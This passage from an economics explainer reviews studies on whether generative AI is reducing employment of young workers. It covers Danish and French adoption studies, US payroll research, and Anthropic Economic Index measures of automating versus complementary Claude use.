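All the estimates so far rely on exposure. Data from Denmark allow a more direct test because they show who has adopted AI. *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2026) surveyed 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces in late 2024 about their use of AI chatbots. The survey covered 11 highly exposed occupations, including customer support, software development and marketing. The paper linked the answers to official records of pay and hours, then used difference-in-differences to compare adopters with non-adopters before and after ChatGPT appeared.

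Two years after the launch, the researchers found no effect on earnings or recorded hours, and could rule out average effects larger than 2%. They found no effect even among people who used chatbots every day or said they saved more than an hour a day.

Young people's employment has also declined in several occupations exposed to AI in Denmark, but no faster at workplaces that encouraged chatbot use than at those that did not. Early-career workers made up about 8% of employment in the occupations studied, and their share fell by about 0.6 percentage points. Humlum and Vestergaard calculate that the largest effect consistent with their data would account for only 0.14 points of that decline, a little under a quarter.

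France shows a similar pattern. In *Generative AI*, a Banque de France study published in October 2026, Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues find that since the end of 2022, hiring of young people on permanent contracts has fallen more in occupations more exposed to AI. Fewer contracts are ending too. Yet total employment does not differ significantly between firms that report using AI intensively and other firms.

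These results could be compatible with the American ones. Suppose that young people's employment in exposed occupations falls by 10% both at firms that use AI and at firms that don't, and stays the same in other occupations. Comparing occupations would then show a 10% fall, while comparing firms would show no effect. If higher interest rates made every firm cut back on junior office staff, the comparison of firms is right that AI had no effect. But it misses a real effect if firms without AI stopped recruiting because they expected AI to reduce their need for juniors soon, or because they lost business to rivals that used AI.

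Adopters and non-adopters are also hard to separate, since 41% of workers at Danish workplaces that did nothing to promote chatbots had used them on the job. Humlum and Vestergaard think that effects on non-adopters are small, partly because the 11 occupations have kept a stable share of all hours and earnings in Denmark. That stability is reassuring about employment as a whole, but there could still be fewer openings for beginners. Their records also stop in December 2024, and the gap in the American payrolls has continued to grow since then.

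However, research summarised by Lambert and Schindler found that American companies that advertised for staff to integrate generative AI into their work reduced junior employment relative to other companies, mainly by hiring more slowly. Frank and colleagues date the start of this decline to 2023, but point out that in the same data junior employment had already begun to lag behind senior employment in mid-2022. Companies that recruit AI specialists are also unusual and may have had other reasons to want fewer juniors. The Danish study, by contrast, covers ordinary workplaces where employers encouraged staff to use a chatbot.

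## Do jobs fare better where AI complements workers than where it automates tasks?

Brynjolfsson claims that AI has different consequences when it helps workers than when it replaces them. Exposure scores cannot be used to test this claim because they count an occupation as exposed in either case. Brynjolfsson and colleagues therefore combine the payroll records with data on how people use Claude. They find that young people's employment has declined mainly in occupations where people appear to use Claude to automate tasks.

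### How Anthropic sorts conversations

The usage data come from the Anthropic Economic Index, a series of reports on what people ask Claude to do. Handa, Tamkin and colleagues (2025) set out the method in *Which Economic Tasks are Performed with AI?*, using a million conversations from December 2024 and January 2025. Claude matches each conversation to a task in O*NET and assigns it to one of five patterns, or to none.

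| Pattern | Group | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Directive | "Automative" | Putting a technical document into a given format |
| Feedback loop | "Automative" | Fixing a program as the user reports each new error |
| Task iteration | "Augmentative" | Drafting a marketing strategy, then adding figures at the user's request |
| Learning | "Augmentative" | Explaining how neural networks work |
| Validation | "Augmentative" | Checking a database query that the user wrote |

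In this first sample, augmentation made up 57% of conversations and automation 43%. Automation overtook augmentation in the third edition of the index because directive conversations had risen from 27% to 39% of the total in eight months (*Anthropic Economic Index report*, 2025). Augmentation has since regained the lead. The latest published shares, for February 2026, are 53% augmentation and 44% automation, according to a summary in Business Data Solutions' *Anthropic Economic Index report 5* (2026).

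These shares describe Claude's consumer app. Companies can also connect their own software directly to Claude, and Anthropic found in its January 2026 report that automated use dominated this traffic. *Learning curves* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that the automated share had fallen sharply by February.

The balance also depends on whether feedback loops count as augmentation. *The AI Skills Shift* (2026) counts them that way and concludes from the index's data that 78.7% of interactions are augmentative. Feedback loops make up 32.5 percentage points of that, so the same data would show a small majority for automation under Anthropic's own definition. Anthropic's examples of feedback loops and task iteration are also hard to tell apart. In the June 2026 edition, Anthropic (2026) gives editing an email and then making it more casual as an example of a feedback loop, but this closely resembles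 the marketing strategy example that Handa and colleagues class as task iteration.

### Employment by type of use

For each occupation, Brynjolfsson and colleagues measure what share of related conversations used AI to automate work and what share used it to augment workers. Accountants and receptionists rank among the highest for automation, while chief executives, nurses and maintenance workers rank high for augmentation. Employment of 22-to-25-year-olds has fallen in the occupations with the most automating use. It shows no such pattern when occupations are ranked by augmentation, and has grown about as fast in the top fifth as in any other.

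People also tend to use Claude more in the occupations where they automate more. To separate how much people use Claude from how they use it, the economists estimate together how automating use, complementary use and total use are each associated with employment growth. The table shows the percentage-point difference in employment growth between November 2022 and June 2026 for each additional standard deviation of automating or complementary use. A standard deviation is roughly how far a typical occupation lies from the average.

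| Age | Automating use, March 2025 release | Automating use, later releases | Complementary use, March 2025 release | Complementary use, later releases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22–25 | −9.8* | −8.4* | +1.6 | −1.0 |
| 26–30 | −3.6* | −4.1* | +1.0 | −0.2 |
| 31–34 | −1.7 | −1.8 | +1.4 | −0.1 |
| 35–40 | −1.4 | −1.8* | +0.4 | −1.2 |
| 41–49 | −0.8 | −0.8 | +2.4* | +2.4* |
| 50 and over | −0.6 | −0.4 | +1.5 | +1.4* |

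*An asterisk marks estimates that are statistically significant at the 5% level.*

Among the youngest workers, employment growth is about 10 points lower where automating use of AI is one standard deviation higher. This association weakens with age and is close to zero for workers over 40. Complementary use has no clear association with employment among young workers and a small positive one among workers over 40.

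The later releases, from September 2025 to April 2026, add use through companies' own software. With these releases, the result for automation stays much the same, but complementary use looks less helpful to younger workers. Brynjolfsson and colleagues call this pattern "mixed". Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators* (2026) also finds that young people's employment tracks automating use but not augmenting use. However, it relies on the same payroll company and the same index, so it adds little independent support.

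According to the payroll study's abstract, employment is flat or rising where AI complements workers. The evidence that young workers benefit is weak, because the March 2025 estimate of +1.6 points is compatible with anything from about −2.5 to +5.7. The evidence linking automation to fewer young workers is much stronger than any evidence that complementary use protects them.

The contrast between automating and complementing uses of AI is harder to explain without AI than the way the effect on jobs fades with age. Brynjolfsson and colleagues consider this age pattern their most direct evidence of how AI affects jobs, and argue that interest rates, education and remote work would not predict it. But almost anything that reduces hiring hurts young people most, so the age pattern is not very distinctive.

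### Problems with the measure

The two rankings may pick out different kinds of jobs, which could explain the results without AI. Nurses and maintenance workers rank high for augmentation, but GPT-4's ratings put nurses in the middle quintile of exposure and maintenance workers in the second-lowest. Accountants and receptionists are in the highest quintile. Demand for nurses may have held up for reasons unrelated to how people use Claude. The estimates in the table also do not adjust for education or remote work.

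In the later releases, the examples of high augmentation include marketing managers and computer managers, but no longer nurses and maintenance workers. The estimate for young workers also falls from just above zero to just below it. These changes would be expected if the first ranking partly separated hands-on work from office work, although the change in the estimate is small enough to be due to chance.

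Some occupations also have very few Claude conversations to classify. The average occupation in the lowest fifth for augmentation accounts for 0.01% of conversations, compared with 0.33% to 0.47% in the top three fifths. The ranking therefore partly reflects how much people use Claude in each occupation. Brynjolfsson and colleagues get similar results when they drop occupations with little Claude use, which answers much of this objection.

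All the data come from one company's users, which is harder to correct for. Computing and mathematical tasks made up 37% of the first sample, but these occupations employ about 4% of American workers. That sample also left out business customers. Handa and colleagues had people check Claude's classifications, but they acknowledge some remaining errors. They also note that many questions about nutrition probably come from people planning their own meals, not from dietitians.

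The index also doesn't record what people do with Claude's answers. Handa and colleagues suggest that it may understate augmentation, because users can edit the text after leaving the chat. That is possible, but most writers in Noy and Zhang's experiment changed little after pasting in ChatGPT's text. A long conversation could also end with a manager deciding not to hire an assistant, and the index would still count it as augmentation.

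Whether AI use looks like augmentation or automation also depends on the product. In the June 2026 report, Anthropic compares its chat products with Claude Code, an agent that can work for hours without supervision. The typical chat that produced a blog post or article had 13 rounds of back-and-forth, while the typical Claude Code session that produced a blog post had one human prompt. As people move to agents, an occupation could shift towards automation in the data even if its tasks stayed the same.

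The index also describes use only from late 2024 onwards, whereas the employment changes begin in November 2022, so usage could partly be a result of those changes. For instance, a team with fewer juniors might hand more work to Claude. When Frank and colleagues measure exposure by actual use of Claude, they also find that unemployment risk began rising before ChatGPT's release, so job prospects may already have been worsening in occupations where people now use Claude heavily.

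Young people's employment fell more in states where people use Claude more. In the states with the highest use per worker, employment of 22-to-25-year-olds in the most exposed occupations fell by about 19%, while the decline was smallest in the states with the lowest use. This pattern is consistent with AI reducing employment, but states that adopt AI early probably also differ from other states in their industries and in how common remote work is.

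Finally, the index sorts conversations into existing tasks, so it largely misses new kinds of work. Brynjolfsson and colleagues regard new products, services and tasks as the strongest form of complementarity, so their measure may leave out the most important way AI could help workers. Frank and colleagues cite an experiment in which employers saw evidence of what AI can do. The employers concluded that they could automate more white-collar work than they had thought, but they did not change their hiring plans to match, and they expected new complementary roles.

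### Why the payroll study dropped the word "augmentation"

Earlier versions of the payroll study used Anthropic's term "augmentation". The August 2026 version uses "complementary usage" instead, because "labour-augmenting" already has a technical meaning in growth economics. In growth models, output depends on capital and effective labour, A × L, where L is the amount of labour and A is how much each unit accomplishes. A technology is labour-augmenting if it raises A.

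An increase in A raises productivity, but firms may or may not want more workers as a result. "Complementary" is a better name for AI that makes workers more valuable to employers, but the term may overstate what the data measure. A back-and-forth conversation with AI is evidence that a person stayed involved, but not that an employer will want to hire more people like them.

### Codified and tacit knowledge

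Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that AI replaces codified knowledge, learned from textbooks and written procedures, and complements tacit knowledge, learned through practice and from colleagues. Recent graduates have plenty of codified knowledge but little tacit knowledge. If AI can do the routine, easily checked work that used to justify hiring them, firms will need fewer beginners, while experienced staff will become more productive.

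To test this, the economists score each occupation on both kinds of knowledge. The codified score combines the formal education a job requires with knowledge and activities such as mathematics, law and data analysis. The tacit score uses required experience and on-the-job training, along with activities such as coaching and resolving conflicts. Young people's employment has grown more slowly in occupations that rely more on codified knowledge, while employment of mid-career and senior workers has grown faster in those that rely more on tacit knowledge.

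The codified result is the weak point because it is no longer significant after the economists control for the share of workers with a degree. This is unsurprising, since required education is a main component of the score, but it means that a general shortage of graduate jobs could explain the result. The tacit result remains significant with the same control.

Frank and colleagues report seemingly contrary evidence. They used millions of university syllabuses to estimate how much of what graduates had studied was exposed to language models. After ChatGPT appeared, graduates with more exposed courses found their first job faster, and they earned more if they entered a highly exposed occupation. If AI had simply made taught knowledge less valuable, these graduates should have done worse. But the comparison covers only people who found a job within three years and relies on estimated salaries,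 so it could miss the graduates AI hurt most.

Anthropic's survey of about 9,700 Claude users gives some support to the part of the theory about tacit knowledge. People with at least 15 years' experience estimated that AI could do a smaller share of their tasks alone than people in their first year of work did, a difference of about 10 percentage points. Asked what AI would never be able to do, respondents most often mentioned work that needs judgment and an understanding of context.

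However, AI may be able to acquire tacit knowledge, since the customer support assistant seems to have passed on some of the best agents' habits. If this became common, experience would protect older workers less than it appears to now.

### What job advertisements add

Job adverts, unlike payroll records, describe the work a firm wants done. Research by Seyed Mahdi Hosseini Maasoum and Guy Lichtinger, summarised by the Stanford Digital Economy Lab, finds that tasks exposed to generative AI are increasingly disappearing from adverts for junior jobs, even within the same occupation. This is closer to direct evidence of automation than a fall in headcount is, but employers could also be redesigning junior jobs around the tasks that people still do best.

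Other studies of job adverts, cited by Frank and colleagues, find no reduction in hiring where AI adoption is highest. Brynjolfsson and colleagues note that generative AI can lead employers to advertise more jobs that they have less intention of filling, so adverts may also be becoming a worse guide to hiring.

### One worker's automation, another's augmentation

Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb raise a more basic objection. If automating one person's task can augment someone else, it is hard to tell from the type of use who benefits. Someone who uses Claude to plan their diet may eat better while a dietitian loses a client, whether the person asks for a finished plan or an explanation of how to make one.

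Anthropic's survey suggests something similar may happen inside firms. People who used Claude in the most automated way were the most optimistic about AI's effect on their own pay and job prospects. Yet over a third of respondents thought a junior colleague had more than a 60% chance of losing their job within a year. These are the expectations of frequent Claude users, who may be unusually enthusiastic about AI, but they are consistent with the idea that automation benefits people who delegate tasks at the expense of those who used to do them.

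The payroll study measures changes in employment, which is close to the test that Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb propose. In their taxi example, automating a scarce skill opened the job to people who lacked it. If that were the main effect of using AI to automate tasks, young people should be among the first to benefit, but their employment has fallen most in occupations where such use is most common. Employment of workers over 40 in the same occupations shows almost no association with such use, so there is no sign that firms responded by employing more senior staff.

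This reply applies only to gains that appear as jobs in the same occupation. Senior staff may be earning larger bonuses, which the payroll data leave out. Other gains may go to people in different occupations, such as a shop owner who no longer pays for a bookkeeper. A comparison between occupations cannot detect these gains.
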